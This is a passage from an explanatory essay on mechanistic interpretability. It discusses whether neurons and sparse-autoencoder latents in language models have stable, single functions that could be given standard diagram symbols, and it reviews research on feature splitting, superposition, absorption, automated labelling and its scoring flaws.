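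They also showed that, under similar assumptions, an SAE too small to hold all the atoms should learn the most common ones, and a larger SAE should keep these and add rarer ones. To test this, they trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one list of numbers. In an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% had a match in all five larger sizes.

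SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents. For principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%. The agreement between SAEs is therefore less likely to be something any method would produce.

Surprisingly, the theory also predicts that splitting should remove the Europe latent only at medium dictionary sizes, when there is room for a few common countries. The latent should return once there is room for Europe as well as its countries. Peng and colleagues found cases of this. For word prefixes, places and species, the SAEs recovered both broad and narrow categories best at one of the two largest sizes.

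These results are good evidence against endless splitting, but 30% of the latents in the 4,000-latent SAE still had no match in at least one larger SAE. The requirement that every combination of features occurs is also hard to meet in real text. And predicting which latents recur doesn't settle whether the network uses them. Still, a symbol is much more likely to refer to something in the network if its latent appears at every SAE size than if it appears at only one.

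The approach assumes that a direction stands for one concept, whatever its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a counterexample by training a single direction that, when added to a language model's activations at four different strengths, steered the model towards four different tasks. Hewitt also trained two directions that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one.

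Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way, so ordinary latents may be more predictable. Still, a reader can't safely assume that doubling the number beside a symbol gives more of the same thing, as doubling the current through a resistor does.

### Neurons as ready-made parts

Identifying a neuron doesn't require training a second network, so it doesn't depend on that network's random seed or dictionary size. Anyone with the model's weights file can find neuron 2760 in layer 28.

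A neuron's address is also not entirely arbitrary. Taylor's method of changing the entries of two joined tensors without changing the result mostly fails in a hidden layer, because the nonlinear function comes between them. For example, ReLU turns the totals (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the totals by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Renumbering the neurons still preserves the result, as does doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights, but these changes don't mix one neuron with another.

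Neurons in many current language models can have large negative activations as well as positive ones. Each neuron adds one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so the two signs push the stream in opposite directions. Cammarata therefore treats the two signs, or "poles", separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. These preliminary figures depend on how many weak activations the analyst includes and on what counts as one job. If Cammarata is right, a symbol should refer to a neuron and a sign. For example, the neuron that adds "John" does so through its negative activations.

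A symbol may also only have to apply when the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero on each token in another Qwen model, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few selected blocks of neurons. The experiment did not alter a further block that is always in use.

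Small groups of neurons carry out some functions. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. They also found that when a question required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons handled individual steps, such as finding the state. Intervening on these neurons could change the model's answer. A symbol for "find the state" could refer unambiguously to such a set, because the diagram can list the address of every neuron in it.

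Facts are more spread out across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. A standard symbol for a neuron's output could therefore be useful in more than one layer.

The number of neurons may be the bigger obstacle. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the experiment on 23 models, keeping only the strongest neurons and allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. As models grew, the share of neurons they needed fell, but the number rose. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. For the model Tigges and colleagues had tested, counting the always-active block raised the share kept under their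 rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

A diagram with 286,000 symbols for one token is too large to read, so neuron diagrams of large models are limited to selected behaviours. The circuit of 100 neurons is much smaller because controlling one grammatical behaviour takes far fewer neurons than preserving everything the model predicts. Latents wouldn't necessarily do better, since replacing a model's activations with them also makes its predictions worse.

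Neurons also leave out part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models pack overlapping features into the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not into MLP neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, neurons are a sensible choice for the MLP layers, but people will still need latents or subspaces to describe the stream between them.

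### Can a name carry over to another model?

A neuron's address is like the designation R7, which identifies a resistor on only one circuit board. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 2760 in layer 28 of a different model probably has a different function. A symbol can work like the resistor's rectangle only if other models have a component with the same function.

The easiest case is a finetuned model, which has been trained further for a new purpose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in finetuned models with the same neurons in the original models. Finetuning largely reused the neurons' existing functions, and the comparison helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in the finetuned model. A set of names made for one model could therefore be used for many models finetuned from it, with checks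 for the neurons that changed.

Names carry over much less well between models trained from scratch. Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained with different random seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. Those models are small and old, and comparing strong activations and what each neuron adds to the output, as the newer work on neurons suggests, might reveal more matches. But such a low figure for models with the same architecture is not a promising basis for a universal list of neuron types.

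Latents seem to be better candidates for symbols. In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a transformer and on Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. Most of the latents they compared had a similar counterpart in the other model. They matched latents by when each was active, so two matched latents could still affect the output differently, as many pairs did in Li's experiment on a single network.

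Researchers can also train one SAE on several models at once, as Li notes Thasarathan and colleagues did for image models. The models then share a list of latents by construction, so their diagrams could use the same symbols. A latent may still do different jobs in different models, and researchers would have to remove its contribution from each model separately to check.

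## Whether a component has one fixed function

A component can have a definite location in a network and still do different jobs on different inputs. The simplest cause is that the network has too few components to give each job its own, which can be shown with only two neurons.

### Three features and two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and the network uses them to store three features. French text lies along (1, 0), Python code along (−½, √3/2) and Bible verses along (−½, −√3/2). The directions are 120° apart, as widely spaced as three directions in a plane can be. If a feature has strength 1 whenever it is present, the activations are:

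| Features present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Python | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bible | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| French and Python | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Python and Bible | −1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

If the first neuron's activation is −0.5, the text could be Python, a Bible verse, or both at half strength, and that value alone isn't enough to tell which. The best label for this neuron would be something like "French if positive, Python or the Bible if negative".

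Reading both neurons together usually resolves the ambiguity. A later layer can take the dot product of the pair of activations with each feature's direction, then apply ReLU. For Python alone, the dot products are −½ for French, 1 for Python and −½ for the Bible, and ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this method recovers any single feature exactly, whatever its strength. If French and Python are both present, it picks out the right two features but gives each only half its strength. If all three are present, the activations are the same as when none are, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

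The example comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial features. They concluded that a triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important, equally rare features. Rarity matters because it makes collisions uncommon. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, all three appear together in about one text in a million.

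A two-dimensional symbol, such as a small compass with three marked directions, would describe this layer well. It would be ambiguous at the centre, where the network is ambiguous too. A symbol for the first neuron alone would still be ambiguous if it listed more meanings, because the reader would need the second neuron's value to choose between them.

Neurons that respond to several features are easier to deal with when those features are at right angles. Shi and colleagues describe two such features, rotated by 45° so that both neurons respond to both. Rotating the axes back gives each feature its own axis, so each can have its own symbol. With three features in a plane, no rotation can separate all three this way.

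### Strong and weak activations

Overlap also makes weak activations ambiguous. Some of the networks Elhage and colleagues trained stored five features in a plane, as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a reading along one of them is 1 when only its own feature is fully present and cos 72°, or about 0.31, when only a neighbour is. A reading of 0.31 could therefore mean that the direction's own feature is weakly present or that a neighbouring feature is fully present. The networks learned a small negative constant that filtered out some of this interference.

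Something similar may happen in language models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent that appeared in several SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. Its largest activations, typically between 14.6 and 14.8, always occur at the first token of a text. But the latent is active on about 30% of tokens, and its much smaller activations later in the text seem to have no interpretable meaning. The paper conjectures that they are interference.

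A symbol could represent this latent if it included a range, such as "first token, if above 14". A threshold would discard most of the information in another latent from the same SAEs, which is active on about 40% of tokens and gets steadily stronger later in the text, because that latent's exact value is informative.

A notation would need separate symbols for these two cases, much as IEC has separate symbols for logic and analogue parts. Chip designers know which kind of part they are drawing, but a researcher studying a latent has to check its whole range of activations for a gap between strong and weak ones, like the gap between logic voltages. Looking only at the strongest examples would not reveal the difference.

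### Latents with missing cases

The "starts with S" latent that misses "short" has a different problem, which researchers call feature absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied it in *A is for Absorption* (2024) by asking the language model Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words. For comparison, they trained a probe for each letter. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations corresponds to a property.

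In the most closely examined SAE, latent 6510 is the "starts with S" latent, and latent 1085 is the more specific latent for "short". The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much "S" as latent 6510.

The model relied on this contribution. Switching off latent 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S part of the latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

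They also reproduced absorption in artificial data with four features. An SAE found all four when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the same kind of pair as "tree" and "sidewalktree". Every SAE they tested on a language model showed absorption, including hundreds that other people had published.

Researchers have since tried to design SAEs that avoid absorption. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, and the smallest group has to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest, which encourages it to learn general features. In a toy model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this design recovered general features that a standard SAE absorbed. But *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that the design worsens hedging, an error in which a group with too few latents mixes related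 features together. For example, the latent for "starts with S" picks up a bit of "short". Hedging and absorption push the latent in opposite directions, and in a toy model the right balance made them roughly cancel. In *Tree SAE* (2026), Cao, Nhat and colleagues trained an SAE to learn pairs of general and specific latents directly.

It is less clear whether simply making SAEs larger helps. In *SAEBench* (2025), a comparison of more than 200 SAEs, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka, according to Shi and colleagues. Word prefixes are one of the cases in which Peng and colleagues saw a lost general latent return in larger SAEs. They measured how often the best latent for "starts with a" activated on words starting with "ab" in an embedding model:

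| Latents in the SAE | Share of "ab" words detected |
|---|---|
| 512 | 96% |
| 2,048 | 24% |
| 131,072 | 95% |

The larger SAEs could also use more latents at once. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many, the dip disappeared, so the main cause may be too strict a limit on active latents. Chanin and colleagues also saw more absorption in sparser SAEs, but doubted that adjusting size and sparsity would be enough to eliminate it.

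A formula from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, shows how much can depend on such settings. They use "absorption" for a related error, in which a whole family such as apple, banana and pear collapses into a single "fruit" latent. Suppose k of the fruits are present, each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, and the SAE pays a penalty λ for every active latent. Separate latents cost kλ. One shared latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of kα², so it is cheaper when

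λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two fruits and 1.25 for five. A researcher's choice of penalty can therefore affect whether a diagram has one fruit symbol or several.

People could let the symbol stand for the probe's direction instead of attaching a list of exceptions to latent 6510. No latent that Chanin and colleagues tested classified first letters as well as the probe did. The model still had the information that "short" starts with S, so the gap was in the SAE's description of the network. But a probe can only find a property that somebody thought to look for.

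### Circles and curves

Some features need more than one number to represent them, even when no other feature overlaps with them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order.

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Both days have the same first coordinate, so a symbol for that coordinate alone would have two meanings. Moving two days forward is a turn of about 103° from any starting day.

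Engels and colleagues call a feature like this irreducible, meaning that no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. They changed activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use the circles to answer questions about adding days or months.

A dial would be the natural symbol for the days of the week, but it is unclear whether the positions between days mean anything. Engels and colleagues thought they might, because the words "early" and "late" moved the representation slightly towards the previous or next day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states.

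Stating a clock time moved the representation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", had a similar effect. When Gupta and colleagues pushed the representation halfway to the next day, the model's prediction of the hour changed by about a minute at most. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

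When a sentence was evenly split between two days, the representation usually stayed in line with one of them rather than falling between the two, but it moved 21–27% closer to the centre. A more accurate symbol would therefore be a switch with seven positions, plus a number for how far the representation is from the centre. The finding may not extend to continuous quantities, such as colour. Gupta and colleagues left those for later work.

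They also cite Feucht and colleagues, who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculation. A dial would then show what the model stores but misrepresent how it computes the answer.

Representing a longer scale can take more dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

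The model represents the count along a curve, but a linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the symbol has the right shape.

Ten latents covered the curve. Each was active over a range of counts, and about two were active at a time. In one example, the word "called" ended 42 characters into a line with a limit of 50. One of the active latents covered roughly 35–55 characters and another roughly 45–65. The next word, "aluminum", didn't fit, so the model predicted a line break. Changing the count within the six-dimensional space was enough to change that decision.

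A diagram could show a character count as ten latents, each with its own range, or as a single gauge that reads 42. The gauge is much easier to read, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces in the latent version a "complexity tax". But to draw a gauge, someone has to recognise the quantity and work out its scale, which is harder for a concept less tidy than a character count. Peng and colleagues consider the two descriptions compatible. They found that small sets of latents could reproduce curved arrangements of dates and colours, so a curve may consist of simpler features that tend to occur together.

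### When the rest of the network matters

The character count also shows that a component's effect can depend on context. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the activations that represented the count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. The model also represented the count at other positions, where it had little effect on the output.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes another line-breaking experiment, in which removing a helix that represented the count had little effect at ordinary line widths but increased errors on longer lines. Someone who tested only ordinary widths might have concluded that the helix did nothing.

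Neither result rules out a standard symbol. A fuse also makes no noticeable difference until there is too much current, but it has a standard symbol, which works because engineers know when the fuse will blow. For a network component, people have to discover the condition by testing unusual inputs as well as common ones.

Context can also move the representation itself. Gupta and colleagues found that, in ordinary web text, the words before a weekday shifted the representations of all seven possible days together. The activations for a given day were typically 0.65 of the circle's radius from their average, a large distance given that neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart. After the researchers subtracted the shared shift, that distance fell to 0.23.

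Engineers handle a similar difficulty by measuring voltages relative to a common point, the ground, which they mark on the diagram. Readers could use a weekday dial the same way by measuring from the centre of the circle for each text. To find this centre, Gupta and colleagues ran each text seven times, once with each day of the week.

Removing one component can change what others do. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Three attention heads were mainly responsible for copying "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little started to copy the name, an effect known as self-repair.

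Part of self-repair can come from the way transformers rescale the residual stream. If removing a head makes the stream 10% smaller overall, rescaling makes everything left in it about 11% larger. The backup heads' response goes beyond rescaling, but their weights haven't changed, so they apply the same rule as before to different inputs.

A backup head's symbol could be labeled "copies the name if the main heads don't", much as an electrical plan can include a standby generator. Self-repair is a bigger problem for the accuracy test, because someone who removed the main heads and looked only at the output would conclude that those heads were mislabeled. To measure a head's direct contribution, researchers can remove it while holding the later components at their original activations, which stops those components from compensating.

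The conditions that determine a component's function are hardest to draw when nobody knows what they are. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, like neurons, can have several unrelated roles. A list of these roles shows what a head might do, but the reader also needs to know which role applies to a given text.

### How large are the exceptions?

Some researchers think most components have one main function and the exceptions are minor. The neuron findings of Cammarata and of Shone and Dunlap support this view. Superposition is also compatible with it if collisions are rare. Peng and colleagues would attribute many irregular latents to SAEs that are too small or too sparse.

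This view seems plausible for neurons, but it depends heavily on which activations people count. In a text of 100 tokens, the first-token latent would be active on about 30, and its label would be right for only one of them, or about 3%. If only activations above 14 count, the label is right every time. Researchers who agree on all the measurements could still disagree about whether this latent has one function.

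Counting a component's effects on the output would be fairer than counting its activations, because a weak activation may change almost nothing. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, from showing that information is present to predicting the results of changes that were not used to form the explanation. Researchers would need evidence near the top of that ranking to decide whether a component has one main function.

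Researchers could fix a label, including any sign or range, before testing it on new text. The sample should include both weak and strong activations, as well as cases where the property is present but the component is inactive, which would catch words like "short". For each input, they would remove the component's contribution twice, first holding later components fixed and then letting them respond. They could then measure how much of the component's total effect the label accounts for and how often it predicts an effect that doesn't occur.

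A standard symbol with a stated error rate would be good enough for many purposes if one label accounted for, say, 95% of the effect of most components, even on unfamiliar kinds of text. If that figure dropped sharply on unfamiliar text, the label would mostly describe the original sample.

Board games allow a simpler check because people already know many of the properties to look for. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves. Single latents from the best SAEs averaged 0.48 out of 1 at detecting board properties. Linear probes scored 0.98, and SAEs trained on a network with random weights scored 0.11.

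The model had therefore learned the board properties in a form that was easy to read, but single latents often did not match them. Some of those latents might still have had one function that wasn't on the researchers' list. Running the same test on the model's neurons would show whether neurons match the known properties any better than latents do.

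## Describing components in prose and in formal patterns

Even a component with a single function needs a description so that others know what it does. Researchers usually write the description in English, which is convenient but can mislead. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers gave to parts of their programs without evidence that the names fit. A program might record, for instance, that HAPPINESS IS-A STATE-OF-MIND. The program contained no other information about happiness, but readers could easily credit it with what they themselves knew.

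McDermott proposed replacing the suggestive names with meaningless ones to see whether the programmer still admired the system. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* quotes an example in which STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, so that the program states much less impressively that happiness is a G1073.

The voltage divider passes this test. An engineer could call both resistors G1073s and still calculate 6 V from their resistances and Ohm's law. Without the words "Python code", a diagram of latents gives the reader only an index number and a list of weights. But a label like that isn't necessarily wishful. If it was written after studying the component's activations, it is a prediction that other people can check.

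### How a language model writes a label

Large networks have too many neurons and latents for people to label by hand. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Most later tools follow the same steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and keep the passages that activate the component most. Some pipelines, including the one in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), sample weaker activations too.
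2. Show some of these passages to a language model, the explainer, and ask what the active tokens have in common.
3. Give the resulting label to another model, the scorer, and test how well it predicts the component's behaviour on other passages.

Suppose the passages include "doors open at 7:30 p.m." and "the 4 p.m. train". The explainer might write "times in the afternoon or evening". That sounds reasonable, but the component may respond only to "p.m." and ignore "eight in the evening", so the third step is essential. Researchers use several kinds of score:

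| Score | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Can the scorer predict the activation on each token from the label? |
| Detection | Can the scorer tell which passages activate the component? |
| Fuzzing | Can the scorer tell whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones the label describes? |
| Generation | Do new texts written to fit the label activate the component? |
| Steering | Does turning the component up or down change the output as the label suggests? |

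The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations, a, and the predicted ones, s:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

where ā and s̄ are the averages and the sums run over all the tokens. The correlation ignores scale, so a scorer that predicts 0, 1 and 2 when the real values are 0, 10 and 20 gets a perfect 1.

Only steering tests how the component affects the rest of the network. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) calls steering its most rigorous test because the intervention has to change the intended meaning without making the text incoherent.

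### Coffee, coffins and other mistakes

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, an early check of OpenAI's labels, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, as only about 0.6% of the labels did. On average, 64% of the test sentences that fitted a label activated the neuron, and 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron fitted its label. One neuron, labelled "days of the week", responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday. It also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

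A label can get a high simulation score despite such errors because the test uses so few passages. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. The mistake can show up only if a random passage happens to contain "2001". If a share p of all passages contain it, the chance of that is

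1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

or about 0.5% if one passage in a thousand does. Half of the label is wrong, but it would nearly always get a perfect score.

They also tested whether the neurons had the effects their labels implied. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer to 2001. On most tasks of this kind, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, and far less than neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words.

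Some labels were too vague to test properly. For example, "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and more than 30% of labels contained the phrase "related to". People who find these labels in a database can't ask whoever wrote them what they meant.

Those labels came from an early method, but more recent labels have similar faults. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied latents of Llama 3.1 8B on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents with automatic labels. One labeled "references to coffee" also responds to "coffin". When they suppressed it and had the model complete a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Both the latent's activations and its effects suggest that it represents the letters "coff".

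Two latents in earlier layers have exactly the same label but different activations and effects. A reader who treated these three latents alike, as engineers can treat resistors, would make mistakes. Another five coffee latents are in a single layer and have slightly different labels, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label. Only two of the five sets of terms drew the strongest response from the latent with the matching label.

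*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts such failures by cause. An explainer can miss a pattern in the spelling, as with "coff", or in the context. For example, the latent that Neuronpedia labels "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responds after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink is poison. A better explainer can fix these two problems, but not those in the latents themselves, as when a latent responds to an incoherent mixture or two latents divide one concept arbitrarily.

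Better explainers do exist. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, compared Neuronpedia's default labels, which the small model GPT-4o-mini wrote, with labels from two stronger models and from a model they trained for the job. These are the scores out of 100 for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

| Who wrote the labels | Generation | Effects on output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 63 |
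| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 63 |
| He and colleagues' trained model | 46 | 71 |

One latent responds to the Dart programming language. Its default label was about web development and programming instructions, and a text written to fit that label didn't activate the latent. The trained model's label named Dart, and a text based on it activated the latent strongly.

The two stronger general models nearly doubled the generation score in this layer, though they helped much less with a larger network, Gemma 2 27B. They raised the score for effects on the output by at most 7 points in any of the six layers tested. This gain may have been smaller because the standard method shows the explainer only the inputs that activate a latent.

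### Scores that don't depend on the label

The scores have problems too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests of latents in GPT-2 small. By Chen's reconstruction, the software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the latent was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language models, which were given the label and the text, scored 0.838.

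The rule had an advantage because Chen supplied it with the number of marks the software put on the inactive passages. A version without this information still scored 0.902 on a new set of 500 latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

A high fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence that a label is good, though Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks. The labels did carry some information. On ordinary passages without these clues, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it had the right labels and 0.01 when Chen shuffled them.

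In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the texts, the explainer and the wording of the labels. The random choice of activating passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores on one small model, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly steady, but the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. A committee that gave standard symbols to the highest-scoring latents could therefore get a different list each time it ran the test.

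*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes its labels as brief anchors to help the reader and doesn't treat them as definitive names.

### Several labels for one component

A single label is incomplete if a component does several unrelated things. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) give each component five labels in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. PRISM takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the component's activations, which covers a wider range than the few strongest examples. It sorts the passages into five groups by meaning and uses a language model to label each group.

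OpenAI's researchers described neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's labels for it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

Kopf and colleagues scored a label by having a model write texts about the concept and comparing the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on ordinary texts. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the texts about the concept always activated the neuron more than the ordinary texts did.

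| Labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL | Score |
|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five | 0.85 |
| Average of PRISM's five | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's single label | 0.64 |
| Best of five after shuffling labels between neurons | 0.65 |
| Average of five after shuffling labels between neurons | 0.52 |

Comparing the best of five labels with a single label is unfair, since even the best of five shuffled labels scored 0.65. The rise from 0.65 to 0.85 does suggest that at least one of PRISM's labels usually fits well. The average PRISM label was no better than OpenAI's. On latents from Gemma 2, a rival method that also uses effects on the output scored 0.58, slightly above the 0.54 for PRISM's best label.

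PRISM always makes five groups, however many functions the component has. If the five labels are nearly the same, the component may have only one function. Specific labels make it easier to tell which one applies to a given text. In *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, one neuron has separate labels for the plus sign that marks an added line in a code diff and the "#" that starts a Python comment.

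### A small language for describing latents

Huang and colleagues had suggested replacing English with something stricter, such as a programming language. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a small language for describing latents, the closest thing so far to a standard vocabulary for them. It is named after regular expressions, or regexes, which programmers use to search for patterns in text. The team looked through thousands of latents on Neuronpedia and added elements to the language for recurring patterns until it could describe every latent they examined.

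The language has three basic elements:

| Element | What it matches | Example | Matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` | "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Anything in a category | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |

A "symbol" in this language is just a piece of literal text, unlike the symbols in a circuit diagram. Larger patterns combine the elements:

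```
[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]
[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]
[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]
@{:context politics:}([:field color:])
```

Elements written side by side must appear in that order, so the first pattern matches "7:30 p.m." The vertical bar means "or", so the second matches "black and white" and "green or yellow". Boggust and colleagues call both operations composition. The question mark in the third pattern is a quantifier that makes the colour optional, so the pattern matches "a red rose" and "a daisy". The last pattern applies only in a political context, so it matches "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple".

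Their political example uses `symbol` instead of `field`. By their definition, that pattern would match only the word "color". This is presumably a slip, and the strict definitions make it easy to notice. Readers might miss a similar slip in an English label.

Only part of the language passes McDermott's test. In `[:symbol p.m.:]`, the pattern matches the letters themselves, so renaming them would change the claim. In `[:field time:]`, "time" is an ordinary English label, and a reader couldn't tell what `[:field G1073:]` meant. The language defines what a field is but not what counts as part of any particular field, so a person or a language model still has to decide whether "noon" is a time.

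### How the patterns compare with prose

Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 latents per layer from three sets of SAEs, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B. They compared semantic regexes with two prose methods. Token-act-pair follows OpenAI's original approach and produces short descriptions. Max-acts shows the explainer more passages and produces longer descriptions.

| Measure | Semantic regexes | Short prose | Long prose |
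|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Detection | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Fuzzing | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Purity | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Effects of steering | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Identical descriptions on repeated sampling | 33.6% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Median length in characters | 41 | 55 | 139 |

The lengths cover all three sets of latents, and the other figures are for GPT-2. Purity measures whether the strongest activations occur only on text that fits the description.

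Boggust and colleagues conclude that the patterns are about as accurate as prose. This is a fair conclusion for generation, but it slightly overstates the patterns' accuracy on the other measures. The long prose scored higher on every measure of accuracy, most clearly on purity and steering. The scorer learned the pattern language from a brief description and a few examples, so it may have misread some patterns. In a separate test, using the larger GPT-4o as both explainer and scorer hardly changed the comparison.

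For a standard, consistency matters more than small differences in these scores. Boggust and colleagues took five latents per layer and described each one five times, using a new sample of passages each time. The patterns were identical 33.6% of the time, so they usually differed between samples, even though the comparison favours short descriptions. Long sentences rarely match word for word, even when they mean the same thing.

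Identical descriptions make duplicates easier to find. Two latents in different layers of Gemma both respond to the word "Advertisement". Their prose labels are "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but both patterns are `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, so a program can match them. The three latents labeled "references to coffee" did not behave alike, so somebody still has to check that these two do.

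Researchers can also count the elements in each pattern as a rough measure of complexity. When Boggust and colleagues counted them for 1,000 latents per layer, the later layers generally needed longer patterns, with more fields and fewer lexemes. Counting the words in a prose label would be much less informative, because an explainer can use twenty words to describe a single token.

### Testing the patterns on readers

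Boggust and colleagues also tested the descriptions on 24 AI experts from their own organisation, using 12 latents from GPT-2. Each expert read three patterns and three long prose descriptions, each for a different latent. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one near miss that shouldn't.

The score was the strongest activation from the three phrases minus the activation from the near miss. For example, if the phrases gave activations of 4, 9 and 6 and the near miss gave 2, the score would be 9 − 2 = 7. Readers did at least as well with the patterns on 9 of the 12 latents.

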